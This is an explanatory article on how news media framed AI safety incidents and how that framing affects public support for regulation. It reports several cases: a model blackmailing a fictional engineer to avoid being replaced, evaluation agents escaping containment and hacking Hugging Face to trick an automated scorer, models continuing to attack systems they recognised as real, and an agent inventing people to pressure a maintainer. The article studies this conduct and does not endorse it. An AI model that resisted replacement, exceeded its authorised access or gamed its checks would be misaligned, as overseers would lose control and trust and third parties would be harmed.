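# AI safety scares, media framing and public support for regulation

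## What a safety scare is and how its effect on opinion is measured

A safety scare is a burst of news coverage and public alarm that follows a report that an artificial intelligence (AI) system misbehaved, or a warning that AI is dangerous. The alarm may or may not be justified. Few people read companies' technical disclosures, so nearly everyone learns of these events from journalists, who decide which to cover, how prominently and in what words. To find out whether a scare makes people want AI regulated, researchers can use concepts and methods from the study of news and public opinion, most of which were developed decades before ChatGPT.

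### Where scares start

Some scares start with a laboratory test result. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4, tested in a fictional office, often threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair after being given information that the engineer was about to replace it. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. A result like this shows what a model can do under pressure, but not how often it would do anything similar in ordinary use.

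Other scares start with an incident outside the laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). This counts as an outside incident because the victim was a real company, but the classification is not clear-cut because the models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills.

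Some scares start with only a warning from an insider or an expert. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and began to speak publicly about its dangers. Another round of warnings, from various people, came in September 2026. A warning is harder to check than a test, which other researchers can rerun, or an incident, which investigators can reconstruct, because people who hear it have little to judge it by except the speaker.

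### Framing, agenda setting, salience and source credibility

Framing means presenting a subject so that some aspects stand out, which can change how people judge it. Scholars have never agreed on one definition, as de Vreese and Lecheler note in *Framing Theory*, but many start from Entman's *Framing* (1993), where to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". Entman writes that communicators use frames to define a problem, name its cause, judge those responsible and recommend a remedy, though not always all four.

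Headlines about OpenAI's disclosures show how differently outlets can frame the same event. In September 2026 the company published reports on six incidents. Axios used a plain headline, Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). CBS News put the judgement in quotation marks in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* (2026). Fortune ran Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026), which credits the company with openness and portrays its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) as rebels. Coverage of the July break-in differed more sharply. Fatimah's story described a model that "went rogue", while Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, ran *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). Readers who think of the break-in as a mistake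 will probably look for better containment, while those who think of a rogue machine may doubt that containment is enough.

The best-known demonstration that wording alone can matter is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman recounts. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the safe option as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it. When they described the same option as one in which 400 people will die, 22 percent chose it. Two news stories about the same incident usually differ in the facts they include as well as in tone, so some of what looks like a framing effect comes from readers learning different facts.

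Agenda setting is the influence of news coverage on which subjects people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those subjects. Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) followed the six incidents of mid-September, and Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) came in October. Someone who read only the headlines would still have seen the subject repeatedly. It would be agenda setting if that person came to see AI safety as one of the country's main problems without changing their view of AI itself.

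The classic evidence for agenda setting comes from McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, and asked each to name the key issues. They also coded the political coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and news programmes that served the town. The emphasis major news items gave to each issue correlated at 0.967 with the voters' judgements of its importance, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw added that this did not prove agenda setting. Editors may have been responding to their readers' concerns, or both may have been responding to events.

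King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, came closer to showing a causal effect. They persuaded 48 mostly small outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects on dates the researchers picked at random. The articles raised Twitter discussion of the policy area by about 62.7 percent of a day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week. So news coverage can make people talk about a subject, though posting about it is not quite the same as thinking it important.

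Salience is how much weight people give an issue compared with others, for instance when they vote. (Entman uses the word for how noticeable a writer makes a detail within a story, but "prominence" is clearer for that.) The full headline on Forlini's October story mentions financial, medical and government data, in which most readers have a stake, and it may well have alarmed them briefly. AI safety is salient for them only if it still matters when they compare it with prices, crime or health care.

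Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy an audience judges a speaker to be. Much of the story about the July incident rested on OpenAI's own account of its failure. Two days after the disclosure, Combs (2026) questioned that account in an article titled *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* Readers who suspect the company of playing down a danger will assume the incident was worse than it reported, while readers who suspect it of boasting will assume the incident was less serious.

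The idea that credible speakers persuade better comes from experiments by the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues in the early 1950s. It is hard to test with news outlets because people who trust a given newspaper differ from those who don't in many other ways. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, avoided this problem by inventing an outlet, "24hr Nation". They told some of their 2,497 American participants that it had won an award for independent journalism, and others that it had won a mock prize for bad journalism. A fake quality report later reinforced each message. The negative messages lowered trust in the outlet by 0.548 points on a five-point scale. Higher credibility made opinion pieces on gun control and trade somewhat more persuasive, but made no detectable difference to one about short-time work, a subject without a party line.

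### Three kinds of evidence

In a content analysis, researchers use fixed rules to code what news stories contain. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) report in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* that a "social progress" frame, in which AI solves problems, appeared in 55 percent of AI news coverage between March and October 2020, and a "Pandora's box" frame, in which AI runs out of control, appeared in 33 percent. These figures cannot show what readers took from the news, and Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience. Coders who simply tally positive and negative remarks also risk giving a buried aside the same weight as a headline.

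A survey experiment is a survey in which researchers randomly assign people to see different messages. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in age, politics and everything else, so researchers can attribute differences in their answers to the messages. This gives stronger evidence of cause than content analysis or polling can. But the setting is artificial, because everyone in a group gets the message, usually with no rival story beside it, and answers within minutes. Researchers can also combine the methods. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) analysed American coverage of AI, then ran an experiment in a representative survey that varied both the message and its source.

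In a repeated poll, a pollster puts the same question to a new sample at intervals. The poll measures opinion as people encounter real news, with other stories competing for their attention. If support for a law rises between August and October by more than sampling error, opinion has moved. But a scare, an election campaign and a round of layoffs may all happen in between, and the poll can't show how much each contributed. A panel, which surveys the same people more than once, helps somewhat. Brewer and colleagues used one and found that following technology news predicted later change in support for AI. This doesn't establish that the news caused the change, because people choose which news they follow.

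The wording of a poll question also affects the answers. Entman cites American survey research from the early years of AIDS, which found that a majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. A trend over time means little unless the pollster asks the same question each time.

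### A worked example

Suppose researchers randomly split 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000. One group reads a neutral text, the other reads a story about an AI incident, and everyone then says whether they support a law on AI safety. If 60 percent of the first group and 65 percent of the second support the law, the difference is 5 percentage points.

Another 2,000 people would have given slightly different figures by chance. For the difference between two independent groups, the 95 percent margin of error is

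1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000) ≈ 0.042,

or about 4.2 points. The interval therefore runs from 0.8 to 9.2 points. If researchers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true effect. Zero lies just outside this one, so the story probably did something, but the data fit an effect of 1 point as well as they fit an effect of 9.

Each group alone has a margin of error of about 3 points. Newspapers print this kind of figure with a poll, and readers easily misapply it to the change between two polls, which has a larger margin. With only 500 people in each group, the margin on the difference would be 6 points, and the same 5-point gap would be too small to distinguish from chance. The same calculation applies to two separate polls of 1,000 people each, one before a scare and one after it, but a gap between them would show only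 that opinion changed, not why.

The measured effect can also depend on when researchers ask, because people may give the answer they think the researchers want, forget what they read, or meet the opposite argument the next day. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, treats an answer as a weighted sum of the considerations a person has in mind, for example 0.5 × A + 0.2 × B. For a question about an AI law, A might be fear of accidents and B a liking for strict rules. A frame changes a weight, such as raising A's from 0.5 to 0.8, while new information adds a consideration, such as 0.3 × C. Coppock hypothesized that the weights drift back while the new consideration tends to stay.

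He tested it with 18 experiments in which researchers questioned participants again about 10 days later. On average, 44 percent of the original effect remained. The figure was 18 percent for treatments he had expected to fade fast, mostly those that only brought existing ideas to mind, and 58 percent for those that supplied new information. None of the 18 experiments concerned AI, so these figures are rough guides. At these rates, the 5-point effect in the example would shrink to about 2.2 points on average, and to 0.9 for a message that works mainly by emphasis. The follow-up would also need more people, about 3,800 per group, just to bring the margin down to 2.2 points. A study of ordinary size that finds "no effect" after ten days may therefore have been too small to detect what remained.

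Some shifts in opinion last for weeks. In one of Coppock's experiments, on newspaper opinion pieces, 52 percent of the effect remained after 10 days and 50 percent after 30. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, likewise found shifts of about half a point on a seven-point scale that lasted at least a month. But opinion pieces make extended arguments, and headlines do not. According to the review *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), most studies find effects that outlast the first exposure, but their durability depends heavily on whether people also meet competing frames, as they usually do after a real scare.

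### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

"The public is turning against AI" can refer to any of four different answers:

| Outcome | A question that would measure it |
| --- | --- |
| Concern | How worried are you about AI? |
| Perceived probability | How likely is it that AI will cause a catastrophe in the next 20 years? |
| Support for a policy | Do you favour a law that requires safety tests before release? |
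| Priority | Which two or three problems should the government deal with first? |

The same person can score high on one of these outcomes and low on another. Someone may put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and still worry a lot because the stakes are so high. Someone else may hardly worry but favour compulsory testing because it sounds cheap and sensible. Only the priority question makes people choose between AI and everything else they want from government, so a large majority can support a law that very few would base their vote on. Even careful researchers mix these outcomes. McCombs and Shaw asked voters "What are you most concerned about these days?" and then rephrased the question as what the government should concentrate on.

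A message can also change people's factual knowledge without changing their policy preferences. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, on four experiments with about 15,000 participants in total. They randomly varied whether people saw true or fabricated stories about crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. The stories had large effects on factual knowledge but close to zero effect on political attitudes and policy preferences, at least in the short term. The experiments did not cover AI, but a scare could work the same way. People might learn that a model broke out of its test environment without changing their view of a safety law.

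## How a report of AI misbehaviour becomes a news story

Researchers notice an AI system doing something odd, and their company decides what to publish about it and how to word it. A reporter then picks out what readers will find interesting, often within hours, and an editor shortens that to a headline of about ten words. Corrections come later, if anyone returns to the story. Details can be lost at every stage, including before a journalist is involved.

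News outlets introduced most of the errors in a 2017 story about Facebook chatbots. *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper published that June by Facebook researchers, described training pairs of chatbots to bargain over imaginary books, hats and balls. The training rewarded good deals but not grammatical English, so when two bots practised against each other, their messages drifted into strings of repeated words. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the set-up to keep the messages in English. At the end of July, the technology site BGR ran the headline "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language", and other outlets published similar ones. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called such coverage irresponsible clickbait and pointed out that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. The bots'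 language had drifted, but the researchers had not panicked, and the headlines left out the reason for the change, which would have made the story less interesting.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

The blackmail story of May 2025 began with Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a 120-page technical document that the company released with Claude Opus 4. The blackmail test takes up one passage, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Anthropic's testers gave the model emails revealing that it was going to be replaced and that a fictional engineer was having an affair. They also used the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work) to tell it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

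The testers varied the emails across runs of the scenario. When the emails described a more capable replacement that shared the model's values, the model still attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values.

Fortune first ran Nolan (2025) under the headline "Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair to avoid being shut down". Someone who read only that would reasonably conclude that a real engineer had had an affair. The summary underneath mentioned "a fictional test", and the body text, which Fortune (2025) ran again the next day, described the fictional company and the instruction about long-term consequences. The reporter had kept the context that the headline dropped. Lack of space doesn't explain the omission, since "AI model blackmails fictional engineer in test" is shorter than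 the headline Fortune printed.

Axios' headline *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) leaves out the fictional engineer, but "ability" is an odd word for the result, since any chatbot that can write an email can write a threatening one. The test measured whether the model would blackmail someone when given a motive and an opportunity. The article mentioned that the emails were fictional and that the model tried less drastic measures first. It also reported that Anthropic had put the model at Level 3 on its four-point risk scale. A hurried reader could easily attribute that rating to the blackmail, though the article explained that it had more to do with nuclear and biological weapons.

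PC Gamer reported in its headline that Claude will resort to blackmail in 84 percent of "rollouts". A rollout is one run of a test, but few readers of a games magazine will know that, and without a description of the test scenario the figure looks like a general rate of bad behaviour. In the article, PC Gamer warned that the figure "requires context" and supplied it.

Two of these omissions change the meaning. Leaving out that the scenario was fictional makes a test look like a crime with a real victim, and leaving out that the 84 percent applies to one extreme scenario makes it look like the model's overall rate. Omitting the line about long-term consequences matters less, though it hides the fact that the testers nudged the model.

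A month later Anthropic published a larger study. Willison wrote in *Agentic Misalignment* that the original passage had unsurprisingly attracted a lot of media attention, and noted that Anthropic emphasised the problem was not unique to its own models. According to highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into hypothetical companies with harmless business goals. Models from every developer acted against their company in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals, which corrected the impression that Claude was unusually malicious.

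### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim of the July 2026 break-in, published the first public account of it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. The company didn't know who was responsible and said it could not identify the model, but it referred to an "attacker" and reported the matter to law enforcement. For five days, the public story was that an unknown criminal had used an AI tool.

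On 21 July OpenAI (2026) revealed that the agents were its own in a statement titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". This soft headline left out whose models had caused the incident, but the text was franker. OpenAI had been measuring the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Staff had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests and had left off filters that the company uses on its public products. The models got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test, going to "extreme lengths" for a narrow goal. The original statement did not use the words "rogue" or "escaped".

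Some outlets stayed close to that account, including Axios in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and The Record in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Record also quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Others used stronger language, such as TechCentral.ie's headline *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026), which is vivid but a fair summary of what OpenAI had disclosed.

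The word "rogue" is harder to defend, mainly because the headlines attributed it to OpenAI. Fatimah wrote for Deutsche Welle that OpenAI "said" its models went rogue, and then quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". ABC News ran an Associated Press story under a similar headline, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). A reporter may well judge that a model went rogue, but presenting that judgement as the company's own admission makes it much more persuasive, since firms seldom exaggerate their failures unless, as some critics suspect, they profit from seeming dangerous.

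None of these headlines mentioned the reduced safeguards, though the Associated Press and Axios did in their articles. OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when it added ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The headlines therefore left out a crucial fact for readers wondering whether the ChatGPT on their phone might do this, though the omission matters little for judging what such models are capable of.

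The outside experts in the Associated Press story agreed on the facts but disagreed about their implications. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the break-in "a warning shot to not make them smarter" and thought the response would probably need global collaboration. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that people have faced cyberattacks since the internet began, and that models can use the same skills for defence as for attack. He added that the disclosure suited a company that needed to raise money. Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance firm, wanted safeguards in place beforehand, like brakes in a car. Soares and Thickstun could both be right about the July break-in, because Soares was thinking about the next models and Thickstun about the present ones.

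Reporters kept asking about the incident, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged their questions at a media round table that week, according to Fortune (2026). On 28 July OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that its models had also got into four accounts on other services. Around the same time Hugging Face published a 23-page report, which a reporter for Fortune (2026) compared to a "sci-fi novel". The Associated Press had also mentioned science fiction, at the start of its story.

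### Two more disclosures in a fortnight

OpenAI's statement prompted other organisations to check their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompt stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

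Anthropic stressed that no model had deliberately tried to escape, and judged the incidents "closer to" an operational failure than a failure of alignment (roughly, how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend). But it also reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company's systems, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its next step would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself again that everything was simulated. Only the newest of the three models, a research version, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

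The headlines of Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) and PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) match this account, but the text of some other stories does not. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the company had said its models "broke out" of the test environment, when Anthropic had described an open path. A week later, The Irish Times wrote in a photo caption for *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026) that both companies had "conceded" that their models had escaped, though Anthropic had not. By then, reporters seem to have been describing Anthropic's case as a repeat of OpenAI's.

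The third disclosure came from a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before and after release. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm and said this was not an escape, because its testers had deliberately given the models internet access.

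An average over all seven models hides the fact that the actions came from only two of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it, or about one in five. The other two actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) mentions the permissive test conditions in the text, but its headline is about the models' conduct. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) instead says the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". Both descriptions fit the events, but the first blames the models, while the second blames the people who switched off the filters and connected the models to the internet.

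| Disclosure | How the models reached the internet | Scale | Does "escaped" fit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 21 July | They found unknown software flaws and got out of an isolated environment | About 700 agents joined the attack | Yes |
| Anthropic, 30 July | Staff had left a connection open by mistake | 6 of 141,006 runs | No |
| AISI, 4 August | Testers gave them access on purpose | 10 of 122 runs | No |

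The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned its clients that the three events seemed to have materially different causes, and that conflating them would lead to the wrong remedies. Headline writers had a reason to conflate them, because three similar events can be reported as a trend. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) followed on 10 August, although only OpenAI's case involved models breaking out of containment.

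### The corrections of late August

On 26 August OpenAI published its full account, which it summarised in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, two staff members of the evaluation group METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, published an outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment for the assessment, but OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could redact non-public information.

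The biggest correction concerned OpenAI's own conduct. In July the company had written that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The August timeline dates the security alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. One internal team had already noticed agents getting forbidden internet access in late May. The July sentence was accurate, but it made the company's monitoring look far better than it was. This correction changes the meaning of the story more than anything the headline writers dropped, and a reporter working from OpenAI's statement on 21 July had no way of knowing about it.

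The reported motive also changed. OpenAI had first written that the models broke in to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had made contact through an improvised message board and within hours had worked out how to generate the answers. But the agents expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack was unnecessary.

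METR and Redwood told Fortune that media accounts had commonly got the motive wrong, though the journalists had got that explanation from OpenAI. Forlini's replacement description, "an elaborate cover up", could be misread in a new way, because most people will assume that the agents were hiding from humans. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, however, the agents' reasoning about faking their records was always about fooling the scorer.

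The July headlines had attributed words to OpenAI that it had not used. Five weeks later, the company's own language had also moved close to them. It called the incident a "warning shot", the phrase Soares had used in July, and wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

On 31 August, Anthropic revised its July account, which had leaned towards a purely operational explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it identified two failures in the models themselves, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and added that the design of the tests had contributed. A journalist who had accurately copied the July wording would have reported an explanation that Anthropic changed a month later.

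One reporter had used the word "rogue" as a judgement about a single break-in. Fortune's headlines later used it as a general label, applying it to the further incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September and October.

### Were the models rogue?

In early August, Jennifer Kervin of the Canadian site Digital Journal published *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem* (Kervin, 2026), which objects to the idea of a rebellious machine. Its summary adds that nobody had told the models not to do what they did. The three organisations partly agreed with her. Anthropic saw no evidence in any run of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI concluded that its agent had acted to complete its assigned task.

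If that is right, calling the AI "rogue" blames it for decisions that people made. OpenAI's staff turned off safeguards and did not run their usual monitoring of the models' reasoning on these tests. They also set tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This strongly suggests that impossible tasks led the agents to look for ways to cheat.

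OpenAI's agents departed from their instructions. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions limited the agents to one intended method and warned that any other would fail, though Forlini noted that OpenAI left the prompt out of its report. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but kept considering it. Others refused to take part, so it was possible to recognise the limits. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group, which is hard to describe as pursuing an assigned task.

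Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "rogue". A rogue trader usually wants what the bank wants, which is profit, and breaks the rules to get it. OpenAI's agents fit that description well. A rogue robot in a film has turned against its makers and wants something else, and these reports contain no evidence that OpenAI's agents did this. Many readers probably have the film version in mind. One commenter on Hugging Face's first disclosure, writing before anyone knew whose models were involved, called it "literally the plot of terminator 2".

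A blunter reply to Kervin is that the harm is the same either way. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and replace stolen credentials, whatever the agents were trying to achieve. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that "it was only doing its task" means there is nothing to worry about. But the choice of words still matters, because preventing the next incident depends on the cause. Closing a connection would have stopped Anthropic's models from reaching real companies, whereas OpenAI thought it had closed the connection and its models found a way through.

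"Escaped" is easier to judge than "rogue" because it is a factual claim, which is true of one of the three summer disclosures. "Rogue" can mean so many things that a reporter would do better to describe what happened, for instance that the models broke into another company to cheat on a test.

### Anecdotes and rates

Another criticism concerns the research behind these stories. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI, compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers attached great importance to moments such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" near a swan, which might have been a new compound word or just two signs for two things in view. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his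 own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers. The paper argued that scheming research was repeating the old mistakes by relying too much on anecdote, attributing human traits too freely and lacking a clear theory of what it was testing.

The criticism helps explain why the blackmail test became famous. A threat to expose an affair has characters and a plot, and a journalist can retell it in a sentence. Most of the other tests in the 120-page system card are harder to turn into a story.

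Still, the blackmail result was more than an anecdote, because Anthropic reported a rate, compared versions of the scenario and then extended the work to 16 models. But the 84 percent rate came from one contrived office scenario, so it doesn't estimate how often a model would resort to blackmail in a real office. Some of the research from 2026 answers this criticism better. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could pass by cheating, then put it into simulations that resembled the summer's incidents. The model attacked simulated systems and misbehaved more than it had before that training. This before-and-after comparison supports the theory that rewarding a model for cheating makes it more willing to do harm in order to succeed.

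A single well-documented case can also be enough to refute the belief that models never behave this way outside a simulation, though it can't support a headline about what models generally do. AISI, where Summerfield and colleagues wrote their paper, admitted in its August report that it could not tell how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. It argued that the behaviour deserved attention simply because it was "possible, sustained, and new".

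The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it is to avoid relying on anecdotes, even with plenty of data. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, far more than three people could read. To find the interesting passages, they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They warned that the model's selections might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents in the transcripts were, or be too charitable about their deceptions. The report's most quotable lines, such as "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", reached readers through this process.

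## What news coverage of AI risk emphasises

Up to June 2026, most news about AI concerned business, jobs and kinds of misuse already happening, and only a small part concerned catastrophe. Research teams that counted stories in different countries and years broadly agree, although none gives a separate figure for existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity). The latest count also ends just before the break-in at Hugging Face.

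### How researchers code a story

The rules for a content analysis go into a codebook, which several coders apply separately to the same sample of stories. A common measure of how well they agree is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) trained three graduate students to code 208 American newspaper articles on 40 variables. The coders' agreement scores on a test sample generally exceeded 0.80, where 1 means they always agreed and 0 means they agreed no more often than by chance.

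The students recorded whether each article stressed AI's benefits or its costs. Possible costs counted the same as actual ones unless the article called them unlikely, so a warning of extinction and a complaint about a chatbot that works badly would both count as costs. The students recorded the type of cost separately.

*Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A coder following Vicsek and colleagues' rules would mark the headline as a cost, of the type "fake news, deep fake". The coder would not mark it as hype, despite the words "dramatic surge", because the rules reserve that term for grand positive expectations.

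Other codebooks categorise the same story differently. The entry's summary mentions misinformation, harassment and financial scams. In a scheme with separate categories for malicious use, toxic content and misinformation, the scams clearly belong under malicious use, but harassment could go under either malicious use or toxic content. The public's difficulty in telling real videos from fake ones looks more like misinformation. One article could therefore count towards one, two or three category totals.

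The OECD uses language models to make such decisions. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small model filters out events that seem unrelated, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards (roughly, harms that could have happened) or neither. The monitor included the deepfake story because it "explicitly discusses AI systems" that people used to make synthetic media. But the story describes a year's growth in deepfakes, not an event, so the monitor's total of about 19,700 incidents and hazards includes some commentary on trends.

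The way a frame is defined can also greatly affect how often researchers find it. Brewer and colleagues found their "Pandora's box" frame in 33 percent of AI coverage in 2020, while Vicsek and colleagues found "unforeseen risk, or run-away train" in only 9 percent of articles from 2021 and 2022. Coverage may have become calmer after 2020, and the outlets differed, but a story could easily fit the first frame and not the second. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, proposes a partial remedy. Researchers would still derive their frames from the texts, but would sort them under four shared headings (conceptualisation, newness, user experience and evaluation) so that others could compare the results.

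### The risks that get the most coverage

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives the most detailed count of risks. The researchers, from Northwestern University and the University of Amsterdam, used GDELT, a database of online news, to find English-language articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. After filtering, they had 178,172 links but could download only 31,252 articles. The rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls, so the sample leans towards free news.

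GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, picked out articles that described any effect of AI, summarised each harm in a sentence, and assigned each summary to one of seven categories of risk. This produced 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles. To check the model, the researchers coded 300 articles and 300 harms themselves and compared the results using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or finds false ones. GPT-4o scored 0.82 at picking out articles and 0.90 at assigning categories. Its coding therefore roughly matched the researchers', though another team might classify some articles and harms differently.

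The table covers four of the seven categories and gives the share of harm-reporting articles in each country that mentioned each one. An article can count in more than one category.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
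| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |

The risk category covering inequality, economic and cultural effects and environmental damage was the most prominent in South Africa and the United States. Malicious use was the most prominent everywhere else. Over-reliance on AI and the loss of human agency came last, at 9.3 percent across the sample.

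Allaham and colleagues suggest that the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain why discrimination gets more coverage in South Africa and Israel. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and they say they lack expertise in those countries. The sample also leans heavily on American outlets, which supplied 7,893 of the 12,385 articles. The other 4,500 or so came from 36 outlets across five countries. With so few outlets, one newspaper's habits could be mistaken for a national pattern.

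Coverage changed after their sample ended. TIME reported fewer incidents involving misinformation and discrimination in 2025, but more arising from people's interactions with AI, including "ChatGPT psychosis". Reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

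The newest broad count, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), covers 6,006 articles from 500 major outlets in 45 markets between January and June 2026. Its publisher, CARMA, sells media analysis to communications departments. Among the sources of distrust in AI that appeared in the coverage, job losses made up 20 percent, misinformation and deepfakes 19 percent, cybercrime 18 percent and loss of privacy 15 percent. Attention to job losses had grown from almost nothing, if the older American figures are any guide. Vicsek and colleagues found fear of mass unemployment in just five of their 208 articles.

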